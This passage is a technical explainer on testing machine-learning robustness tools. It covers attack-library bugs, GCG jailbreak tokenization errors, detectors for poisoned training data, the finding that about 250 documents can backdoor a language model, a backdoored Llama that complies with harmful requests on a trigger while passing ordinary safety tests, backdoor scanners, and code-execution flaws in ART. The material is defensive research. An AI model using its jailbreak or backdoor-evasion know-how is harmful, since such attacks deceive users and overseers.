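The reference curve reaches zero at ε₀ = 4, and the clean accuracy is 1, so ρ₀ · ε₀ is 4. The area under each curve is the average of its column, with the 6 counted as 4. The areas are 2.75 for attack A, 3.5 for attack B and 2.5 for the reference. Attack A scores 1.25/1.5, or 83%, and attack B scores 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

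At ε = 4, attack B succeeds on all four images and attack A on three, so a tester who looked only at that budget would have preferred B. At ε = 2, attack A succeeds on two images and B on none. The score avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, but a team that cares about one particular budget should still read the curves at that point, because the attack with the higher score isn't always stronger there.

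The score is also relative. If someone invents a better attack, the reference curve drops and older attacks' scores can fall, even though their code hasn't changed. The benchmark stores earlier results, so it can update the ranking without rerunning the older attacks. No implementation averaged 100% across the models, so even the best one missed smaller changes that others found.

### One attack, several scores

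The most surprising result was for APGD, the Auto-PGD attack in AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ1 norm, the original code averaged 90.9% optimality, while ART's version averaged about 26%. The table shows this gap and four others, two of which come from the extended version's results for single models.

| Attack and norm | Target | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, ℓ1 | Average of five CIFAR-10 models | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
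| APGD, ℓ∞ | Average of five CIFAR-10 models | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| APGD, ℓ∞ | Average of four ImageNet models | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | One defended CIFAR-10 model | ART, 93.3% | AdvLib, 29.4% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | The undefended CIFAR-10 model | AdvLib, 96.9% | ART, 77.4% |

With no limit on the size of the change, ART's ℓ1 attack succeeded on 98.8% of the images, but the adversarial examples it found were much further from the original images than necessary.

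Cinà and colleagues read the code and found that ART starts APGD from five random points by default, while the original code and AdvLib start from one. The extra starts used up the passes at one value of ε before the search reached smaller values. In a rough calculation, ten runs sharing 2,000 passes would get 200 each. If every run used all five starts, it would need 1,000 passes, and the search would end after two runs. If the attack needed an ε of 3 to fool the model on a given image, the search would try 10, then 5, and stop there.

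The low score comes from running ART's default setting with a limited number of passes, and calling that default a bug would be unfair. With enough passes, extra starts can only help an attack. Most ART users probably test at a single ε, so they don't need the search that ran out of passes. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for another attack library, SecML-Torch, even teaches users to run PGD from several starting points and keep the strongest result for each image. A score of 26% therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary ART test misses three quarters of the adversarial examples.

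The restarts may not explain the whole gap. ART has the same default under the ℓ∞ norm, where its average was 77.5%, although the search starts from a different point there. The paper's results also list the original ℓ1 attack as "APGD-ℓ1", a 2021 variant for that norm, and ART's as "APGD", so part of the gap could come from a difference between the algorithms. Rerunning ART's version with one start would show how much the restarts matter.

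The result was reversed on ImageNet, where the inventors' own APGD code scored 39.1% under the ℓ∞ norm and AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues report a similar gap under the ℓ2 norm, 36.2% against 95.9%, but their table of top attacks lists the two versions as performing alike there, so the ℓ2 figures are less certain. They note that the original code uses the usual loss by default, while AdvLib uses the loss built from ratios of score differences. This may explain the gap, since the usual loss can lose its gradient when a model is very confident. The original code came close to the top on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on ImageNet, so a team can't assume that the inventors' version is the safe choice on every dataset.

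No library is best in every case. On one defended model, ART's PGD scored three times as high as AdvLib's, but on the undefended model AdvLib's was better. AdvLib did very well overall, but two of the paper's authors, Rony and Ben Ayed, wrote it. Several of the authors also invented attacks that came first in the ranking. The code and the leaderboard are public, so others can check the results, but outside replication would still be welcome.

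Even a correct implementation can fail badly on an unfamiliar model. AdvLib's version of FAB, one of the attacks in the original AutoAttack, scored between 96% and 99% on four of the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm. On the model with gradient masking, it scored 0.6%, while AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8%. A team that had chosen FAB for its high scores on those four models would have greatly overestimated the gradient-masking model's robustness.

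### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues also found plain programming errors:

- The original code for an attack called BB crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool stops with an indexing error if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's FMN attack has a similar indexing error under the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values change.
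- TorchAttacks' FAB crashes under the ℓ1 norm, because its code has no case for that norm.

The extended version adds that ART's JSMA attack has no untargeted mode, which users will find out quickly. The crashes stop a test halfway, which is a nuisance but fairly harmless, because the test then produces no robust accuracy that could mislead anyone.

Silent failures are more dangerous because they can make an undefended model look almost perfectly robust to a tester. When TorchAttacks' APGD processed images in batches of 128, the counter logged one forward pass and no backward passes. The attack never computed a gradient, so its 5.2% success rate on the undefended model must have come from images the model already misclassified. When it processed one image at a time, the same code was among the best attacks, with a 98.5% success rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

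The benchmark also seems to have a flaw. By the definition above, an attack that changes nothing should have an optimality score of 0%, but Cinà and colleagues list the batch version at 66%. Whatever the reason, the failure shows in the success rate and the number of passes but not in the optimality score, so it is unwise to rank attacks by that score alone.

Similar mistakes may have inflated earlier published results, according to the AttackBench website. The site doesn't list the affected papers, and finding them would require rerunning each paper's evaluation with better attacks.

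A short follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), considers what this means for certification. The EU's AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and companies may use attack results as evidence that they meet them, but results from a weak attack are weak evidence. The paper reports no new measurements. It advises users to audit attack code before relying on it, particularly in safety-critical products.

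### Checking the attack before trusting the result

The easiest check is to attack an undefended model first. A working attack should fool it on nearly every image with small changes, and if it doesn't, the problem is almost certainly in the attack. This check would have exposed TorchAttacks' batch failure at once and raised doubts about ART's APGD under the ℓ1 norm, which scored 12% on the undefended CIFAR-10 model.

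But passing this check proves little, because an undefended model is so easy to fool that even a mediocre attack can look excellent. Under the ℓ2 norm, ART's APGD scored 95.8% on the undefended model but 54.3% on one of the defended ones. The gap between mediocre and excellent attacks appears only on defended models, which are the ones a team most wants to test.

The team should therefore run at least two implementations on its real model and count an image as robust only if both fail to fool the model on it. SecML-Torch makes this easier by running attacks from Foolbox and AdvLib through one interface and combining the results for each image. If one version fools the model on many more images than the other, the team should find out why before reporting the number. Two versions of the same algorithm can fail on the same model, as FAB's did on the masked model, so a second algorithm is also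 worth adding.

Logging the forward and backward passes adds almost no overhead. A count near zero means that the attack didn't run, and an unexpectedly high count can indicate hidden restarts or wasteful code. For example, ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack computes two gradients separately when one backward pass would do, so it completes fewer steps under a fixed limit on passes.

Plotting accuracy over the full range of ε reveals attack failures that a single ε can hide, because accuracy should reach zero when ε is large enough. Foolbox's BB attack succeeded on only about 43% of the CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ∞ norm, even with no limit on the size of the change. A curve that levels off above zero like this suggests a problem with the attack and is not evidence that the model is robust.

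The team also has to keep the attack's settings constant across repeated tests. In the TorchAttacks source code, APGD defaults to one start and ten steps. A team that switched from ART to TorchAttacks and kept the defaults would go from five starts to one. The measured robust accuracy of an unchanged model could then rise enough to pass a gate it had failed the week before. The team can prevent this by recording every setting in the test's configuration, including the number of starts, the number of steps and the loss.

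Running several implementations takes time, so it belongs in the scheduled tests. The per-change tests can use one fast attack that the scheduled tests have shown to be reliable on that model. On ImageNet under the ℓ1 norm, the PDPGD attack scored 97.3%, compared with 98% for APGD, and took about a third of the time. For a test that runs after every change, the time saved is worth the slightly lower score.

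### The same trouble with language models

Attack code for language models has similar problems. *AdversariaLLM* (November 2025) presents a toolbox with 12 attacks, mostly jailbreaks, and describes the errors its developers corrected in earlier code. Most of these errors involve the step that turns text into tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads.

GCG, a well-known white-box attack, adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose tokens that make the model comply. But users of a hosted chatbot send text, and tokenizing text never produces some sequences of tokens. For example, if the request ends with the token "pass" and the attack adds the token "word", the model may receive the single token "password" when someone types the result, so an attack that worked in the laboratory may no longer work.

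Earlier tools checked whether the added string's tokens stayed the same when converted to text and back, but they left out the request and so missed tokens that merge where the two meet. The new toolbox checks the whole conversation. Its developers applied both checks to 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. The old check rejected 54.7% of the candidates and the new one 56.4%. The average difference is small, but it affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the old check were impossible to type.

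Counting impossible prompts would make an attack look stronger than it is. Yet after the developers corrected this and other token errors, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn markers, the attack success rate rose by up to 28% on some models, with the model, requests and algorithm unchanged. Errors in attack code can therefore distort a result in either direction, and in a security test, errors that make a model look safe are more worrying.

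Answers can also change when a common library processes several prompts of different lengths together instead of one at a time, even at settings that should always produce the same answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the standard code reproduced the one-at-a-time answer over 256 tokens in 19% of cases, and the toolbox's code did so in 71%. On one of the six models compared, however, the toolbox's code diverged from the one-at-a-time answer sooner than the standard code did.

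The evidence is narrower than AttackBench's. The developers compared their own code with a few earlier versions, and the detailed results for attack success cover GCG on Llama 2 7B, an already old model. The results show that such errors exist and can matter, but not how common they are across chatbot testing tools.

Text has no obvious ε, or limit on the size of a change, because an attacker can usually type almost anything, so *AdversariaLLM* compares attacks by the number of queries, the time and the number of arithmetic operations they need. It measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from the effort of collecting answers to it. GCG uses most of its computation to search for a prompt, while Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many small random changes to a request, uses nearly all of its computation to collect answers. With only a single total, readers couldn't tell which of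 the two an attacker with limited access could carry out.

Some models' chat templates, which wrap each message in the markers the model expects, automatically insert the current date. The same test can therefore send a different input on Tuesday than on Monday, and the result can change even if the model and prompts stay the same. This is one of the smaller findings, but it may be the most useful for a team that repeats its tests. The toolbox saves the complete token sequence at every step, so a tester can check whether the input was the same.

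## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: testing for poisoned training data

Unlike the attacks described so far, which change the input of a finished model, poisoning happens during training, and a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. In 2018, IBM added a method to ART for finding poisoned items in training data. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced the method at the Black Hat security conference, a few months after the library's launch.

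"Testing for poisoning" can mean simulation or inspection. In a simulation, a team poisons a copy of its own data and trains a model on it to find out how much poison its training process tolerates. This doesn't show whether the real data are clean. In an inspection, the team searches its real data, or a finished model, for poison that someone else may have planted. If it finds none, either the data are clean or the detector is weak, and the team can't tell which from the inspection alone. Simulations help because the team knows which items are poisoned and can check whether the detector finds them. ART's detectors have a function that compares their results with the correct labels, which is useful only when the team already knows which items are poisoned.

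The choice also depends on what the team controls. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, distinguishes training from scratch on collected data, fine-tuning a downloaded model, and paying someone else to do the training. A dishonest contractor can add a backdoor even if the customer's data are clean, so the customer has to inspect the finished model. A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model has much the same problem because it seldom has the original training data.

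### A simulated backdoor

The tester picks a trigger and a target class, poisons a share of the training data, retrains the model, and measures its accuracy on clean inputs and its trigger success. Trigger success is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added.

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) poisoned CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. In one experiment they put a single grey pixel on 250 pictures of planes, labelled them "bird" and added them to the training data. The network's accuracy on clean images was 92.3%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data, a gap too small to raise suspicion. The trigger worked 74.2% of the time with 250 poisoned pictures and 89.8% with 500.

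Trigger success needs a baseline because models confuse some classes even without a backdoor. When plane images contained the grey pixel, the network without a backdoor classified 1.2% of them as birds. For another pair of classes the baseline was 8%, so a trigger success of 10% there would be almost no evidence of a backdoor.

The amount of poisoned data an attack needs varies a lot. Tran and colleagues usually succeeded with 5% of a class poisoned. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used a sticky note on stop signs as the trigger and could not insert the backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned. A team therefore shouldn't rely on a published result to decide what level is safe. It should run the simulation at several levels and with several triggers, and treat a failed attack as evidence only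 about the trigger and amount tested.

In label flipping, the attacker gives training items the wrong label. The plane attack combines this with a trigger, and a person who looked through the "bird" folder could spot the planes. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct, so checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Some of these attacks also keep the trigger out of the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, and the trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. A simulation that uses only flipped labels will therefore overrate any cleaning process that relies on people checking labels.

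### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues developed the detector that IBM added to ART in 2018. The detector relies on the idea that a poisoned network puts clean and poisoned items in the same class for different reasons. For example, the network classifies a real speed-limit sign as a speed limit because of the number on it, but classifies a poisoned stop sign the same way because it looks like a stop sign with a sticky note. The difference should show in the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input.

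The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training item through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the items by class and compress each item's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

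The last step is the difficult one, because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class.

Take an invented class of 1,000 "speed limit" pictures, of which 50 are stop signs with a sticky note. Suppose the clusters come out like this:

| | Small cluster | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 48 | 2 |
| Clean | 12 | 938 |

The detector has found 96% of the poisoned samples, and 80% of the samples in the small cluster are poisoned. Its 98.6% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged nothing would score 95%.

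The team doesn't see the rows of this table, only that one cluster has 60 items and the other 940. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge the clusters. The simplest is to compare their sizes. If the team assumes that an attacker could poison at most 10% of a class, a cluster with 6% of the items is suspicious. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. Chen and colleagues suggest a cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15, but one of their poisoned classes scored 0.09 and some clean ones scored 0.11.

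The recommended method is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and then use it to classify the removed items. Suppose the cluster contains 60 pictures labeled as speed limits, and the new model classifies 46 as stop signs and 12 as speed limits. The ratio of items that keep their label to items that go to the most common other class is 12/46, or about 0.26. A ratio below 1 indicates poison, and the other class shows where the poisoned pictures came from. In the original experiments, nearly all poisoned clusters had ratios close to zero, and clean ones had ratios above 3. The drawback is that this method requires another training run.

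Chen and colleagues found almost all of the poisoned samples in datasets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the activations was 99.97% accurate, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method still worked when one class contained several kinds of sign. But these experiments poisoned between about 10% and 33% of a class, which is more than many attackers need.

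### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' own detector gives each item a score instead of sorting items into clusters. It too starts with a trained network and handles one class at a time. It takes the network's internal representation R(x) of each item, computes the class average R̄, and finds the direction v in which the items vary most. The outlier score of an item is

τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

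or the squared distance from the average along that direction. If the poisoned items sit together, far from the clean ones, they create much of the variation themselves, so v points towards them and they get the highest scores. The team removes the items with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned items it expects, and retrains.

In the invented class, a team that expects 5% poison removes 75 pictures, at best all 50 poisoned ones and 25 clean ones. A team that expects 2% removes only 30 and leaves at least 20 poisoned pictures.

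The filter may not need to catch every poisoned picture. In the plane experiment with 250 poisoned pictures, it missed 57. Retraining still cut the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the baseline of 1.2%, because too few poisoned pictures remained for the network to learn the rule.

Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must work. If s is the poisoned share of the class and σ² limits how much either group varies in any direction, it is enough that the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are at least

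σ · √(6/s)

apart. For a share of 5% that is about 11σ, and for 0.5% about 35σ. The method may still work below that distance, but the formula shows the difficulty: the less poison an attacker needs, the more it has to stand out before the guarantee applies.

The filter removes items from every class, poisoned or not. With ten classes of 1,000 pictures and an expected share of 5%, it discards 750 pictures to catch at most 50, so it can clean a dataset but doesn't indicate whether the dataset was poisoned. ART's documentation page *art.defences.detector.poison* gives a default expected share of 33% and a multiplier of 1.5, so a user who changes neither loses about half of every class.

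*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models that process program code, where backdoor triggers reached a 100% success rate with only 1% of the data poisoned.

### False alarms and informed attackers

Now suppose that all 1,000 speed-limit pictures are genuine, but 60 show electronic signs with glowing numbers. The network may well represent these differently from the rest, so k-means returns clusters of 60 and 940, and the size rule flags the smaller cluster as poisoned. The team then deletes its only examples of electronic signs, and the retrained model misreads such signs on the road.

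Clean classes often split unevenly even without an obvious subgroup. The clean handwritten 4s in Chen and colleagues' experiments split 70/30. One of ART's rules, "smaller", marks the smaller cluster as poisoned, so it would have wrongly flagged 30% of those digits.

Retraining without the cluster helps only if the new model recognises electronic signs that it has never seen. Looking at the pictures is often the best check. ART can make a mosaic of the pictures in each cluster, and a person would need seconds to tell electronic signs from stop signs with sticky notes. Visual inspection works less well for clean-label poison, which is designed to look normal.

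Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They point out that adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a model trained on unpoisoned ImageNet data likely to answer "tennis ball". Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which at least fits the attacker's goal of an effective trigger. The detector would miss a weaker backdoor, but in that case some natural feature would be an even better trigger.

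Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned items can be separated from clean ones in the network's internal representations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that break this assumption by making the network rely on a picture's ordinary content as well as the trigger, so the representations of poisoned and clean pictures mix. The attacks evaded both detectors, and the trigger still had a high success rate, while accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. The attacker needed to control only a small part of the training data and not the training process.

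An attack can have this effect even if it was designed mainly to hide the trigger from people. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), researchers ran spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and let the detector flag 135 per set. Flagging images at random would have caught about 17 of the poisoned ones. The detector caught none in most experiments and about half in the best one, even though the researchers had told it which class to search.

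In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their method. IBM was more cautious in its announcement that year, acknowledging that attackers who know about a defence can bypass it efficiently. ART's documentation now includes a warning about the limitations of activation clustering. Both detectors are still worth running, since many attackers will be lazy or uninformed, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a careful attacker has not poisoned the data.

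### What fits after every change

Simulations are slow because each one requires training a new model. Testing three triggers at four poison levels, with three training runs each to average out random variation, requires 36 models. If each model takes two hours to train, the test takes three days on a single machine. That is too slow to run on every change, and even a scheduled test probably makes sense only a few times a year or after a major change to the training process.

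Inspecting the data takes less extra computation if the team was already going to train the model. Both detectors then need only one pass of the training data through the finished network and some arithmetic, so they can run after each regular retraining. The recommended check on suspicious clusters needs more computation.

Two kinds of check are quick enough to run whenever data change. One is a provenance check, in which the team records where each item came from and who could have edited it, and the pipeline rejects files that no longer match their recorded fingerprint. This catches later tampering, and the team can use the records to find what to remove if a supplier turns out to be compromised, but it can't show that a supplier is honest.

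ART's own provenance defence, which is slower, compares the model's performance with and without the data from each source. A related method in ART, "reject on negative impact", looks for items that make the model worse. Both suit poison that lowers accuracy, but they are poorly suited to backdoors. Chen and colleagues point out that the defender has no test data with the trigger and so sees no drop in performance.

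The other quick check is to run each new batch through the model already in use and list the items where its prediction differs from the label. Suppose a batch of 2,000 traffic signs contains 50 poisoned stop signs and the current model is 97% accurate. Its predictions will differ from about 58 correct labels and, if it has no backdoor of its own, from nearly all of the poisoned ones. A person then has to review about 110 pictures instead of 2,000. This check misses clean-label poison and any poisoned items whose labels the current model has already learned to predict.

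### About 250 documents

Developers train large language models on text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for a very large collection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using the largest poisoning experiments at the time.

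The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

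The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase then exceeded 200 by the end of training. It worked even on the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one.

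For that model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 of its 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to control 0.1% of the text would have had to plant about 600 times as much.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused harmful requests that had no trigger or only something similar to it, so ordinary safety tests would have missed the backdoor.

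The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour and to models of up to 13 billion parameters, and more complicated behaviour may need more. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. So the study doesn't show that someone could backdoor a commercial chatbot with 250 web pages.

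If 250 planted documents can poison a model, limiting untrusted data to a small percentage is not a reliable defense. A developer should instead count the documents that a single outsider could have planted, and 250 is a low number for a popular website. ART's two detectors offer little help because they sort data by class, and ordinary web text has no classes. Most teams can't simulate poisoning at this scale, but they can still simulate poisoning of their own fine-tuning data.

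### Scanning a finished model

A team that downloads a language model usually can't inspect its training data and has to search the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for this, which uses three regularities that its researchers found in backdoored models:

- The models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well, and will repeat parts of them when prompted with the special markers from their chat format.
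- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- Fragments of the trigger often work too, so the search doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it computes no gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. A team could reasonably run such a scan whenever it adopts a new base model.

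The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can access a model only through a provider's service can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss other types of backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

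*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a manner of writing, an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter, rather than by a fixed phrase. The researchers drew 512 short outputs from the backdoored model, and only one was related to the backdoor. That output, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have triggered it. They sampled without a prompt and tested only this sampling stage, so the result isn't a detection rate for Microsoft's whole scanner. But a scanner that relies on leaked poisoned data will have few examples to analyze if a model leaks this little.

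The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent testers ran them on hidden sets of models with and without backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor are fainter in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor. It needs far more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme.

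ART includes Neural Cleanse, an early example of trigger inversion. Khaddaj and colleagues note that it assumes a small trigger, so an attacker can evade it with a larger, natural-looking one, such as a hat.

TrojAI also ran into the tennis-ball problem. Models often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these like planted backdoors. In one exploratory analysis, a clean model performed markedly differently on images of military facilities if they were taken between eight and nine in the morning. Reese and colleagues suggest that future work check whether models with more of these flaws cause more false alarms. An alarm caused by an accidental flaw can still be useful to a security team, provided nobody takes it as proof of sabotage.

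Detectors built for image models also often failed on language models until their developers reworked them. Reese and colleagues consider detection in today's large language models unsolved, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's results are compatible with this view, because its method avoids most of the search by getting the model to leak its poisoned training data, and it was tested mainly on fixed phrases in fairly small models. Scanning a small open model for a fixed phrase is now practical, but there is no good reason yet to trust a clean result when the trigger could be based on meaning or the model is very large.

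Once a team finds a backdoor, it still has to remove it. A team that has the training data can delete the poison and retrain. Chen and colleagues repaired their digit classifier faster by correcting the labels of the poisoned pictures and continuing training, which took 14 passes through those pictures instead of 80 through the full data. Without the data, TrojAI's methods could weaken a backdoor but gave no assurance that it was gone. If a scan finds a convincing trigger in a downloaded model, it is safer to use a different model.

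## Running the toolbox in a pipeline: HEART, security flaws and upkeep

So far, an engineer has chosen each ART attack, run it and looked at the result. In continuous validation, a pipeline loads each new model, attacks it and passes the score to a gate, often with nobody watching. Other systems then depend on ART, so it has to work alongside other test tools and keep up with new versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. It also has to open model files from strangers without giving them control of the test machine.

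### HEART, an edition for military test engineers

IBM's HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) is a smaller edition of ART for testing models at the US Department of Defense. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported the work, according to HEART's documentation. HEART is part of the office's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that supplies AI testing tools.

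Test engineers evaluate models that other people have built, and many of these engineers don't specialise in attack algorithms. HEART therefore offers a selection of ART's attacks, chosen to vary in whether they can be carried out physically, how they change the input, and whether they need white-box access. It comes with guides, worked examples and an app for people who write little code. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* lists modules for attacks, estimators and metrics. The installation file is about 33 kilobytes, so HEART is a thin layer that relies on ART for most of its functions. A bug in one of the selected ART attacks will usually affect HEART as well.

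The main addition is support for MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a set of shared interfaces for JATIC's tools. Each interface specifies the functions a model, dataset or metric must have, along with their inputs and outputs. MAITE does for whole test tools roughly what ART's estimator does for attacks. If a test office has six models and five tools, and each tool expects models in its own format, the office may need 30 adapters. With a shared interface it needs at most 11, one for each model and each tool.

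Shared interfaces also make results easier to compare. Two contractors might each offer the office a model that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs. One reports a robust accuracy of 70% after PGD from a single starting point, and the other reports 62% after PGD from ten. The second model may well be more robust, because it faced a harder test. With HEART, the office can run the same attack with the same settings on both models, using its own images.

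HEART also records metadata about each assessment for quality assurance, which is useful because a score depends so much on the attack's settings.

HEART, however, has only some of ART's attacks. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted 74 attacks in ART, though other sources give different totals because the number depends on the version and on whether variants of an attack count separately. IBM describes HEART's attack module as code for generating adversarial examples, so a team worried about poisoned training data still needs the full ART.

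Another weakness of a fixed selection of attacks is that contractors who know it in advance can tune their models against it. Their scores will then rise even if the models remain vulnerable to other attacks. HEART is therefore better for comparing models than for finding the worst an attacker could do to one.

Dioptra, a free test bed from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also meant for repeatable tests. Users set up experiments through a web page or a programming interface, and a server runs them and keeps a history of the inputs, settings and results. The attacks come from plugins, which can call ART. Dioptra suits an organisation that wants one shared record of many experiments and can maintain a server, while HEART is a Python package that a single engineer can install with one command.

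### Three ways to run code on the test machine

On 12 May 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published three security flaws in ART, affecting versions up to 1.20.1. All three are in ART's component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine-learning pipelines on a cluster of computers. The component lets a pipeline run an ART robustness test as one of its steps. Each flaw could let an attacker run any code on the machine that performs the test.

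| Flaw | What the attacker supplies | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31228 | Text naming the loss function or the optimizer | Python runs the text as code |
| CVE-2026-31229 | A model file | Opening the file runs code hidden in it |
| CVE-2026-31230 | Text giving the range of input values or the input's shape | Python runs the text as code |

The model-file flaw comes from Python's Pickle format, which many PyTorch model files use. Pickle stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can include calls to arbitrary functions. A file that appears to contain only a model's weights can therefore start a program when someone opens it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), an attacker could upload such a file to the storage that the pipeline reads, or change the model identifier in the pipeline's settings to point to one.

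PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting restricts loading to weights and a few other simple types of data. PyTorch's tutorial on attacking a model uses it, but ART's Kubeflow component leaves it out. PyTorch made the setting its default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, so pipelines with that version or later should be much less exposed to this flaw. A team that has kept an older version so that its test results stay comparable doesn't get this protection.

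The other two flaws come from `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code. A pipeline passes its settings as text, and ART has to turn "(0, 1)" into a pair of numbers. `eval()` can do this, but it will also run a command to delete files if someone puts one in the same field. NVD's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail* (2026) traces one flaw to a script that tests PyTorch models with the fast gradient method and uses `eval()` to read the range and shape of the inputs. NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail* (2026) describes the other, where the text passed to `eval()` is supposed to name a loss function or an optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training.

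Both are fairly easy to fix. A parser that accepts only numbers, commas and brackets is enough for ranges and shapes, and a list of permitted names is enough for loss functions and optimizers.

The flaws' severity depends on who can reach the pipeline. NVD has not scored them itself. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists all three at 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which is "critical". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity agency, gives that flaw the same score. Red Hat, which sells the AI platform OpenShift AI, rates both text flaws at 8.8. Its *CVE-2026-31230* rates that flaw "Important", one step below critical.

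The only difference between the inputs to the two scores is the attacker's access. The 9.8 for the model-file flaw is based on an attacker with no account on the system, and Red Hat's 8.8 on one with a low-level account. Red Hat's assumption seems more realistic for the text flaws, since a company would seldom let strangers edit its pipeline settings. But it may understate the risk of the model-file flaw, because a company that tests models from outside suppliers will open the files itself, so a supplier needs no account.

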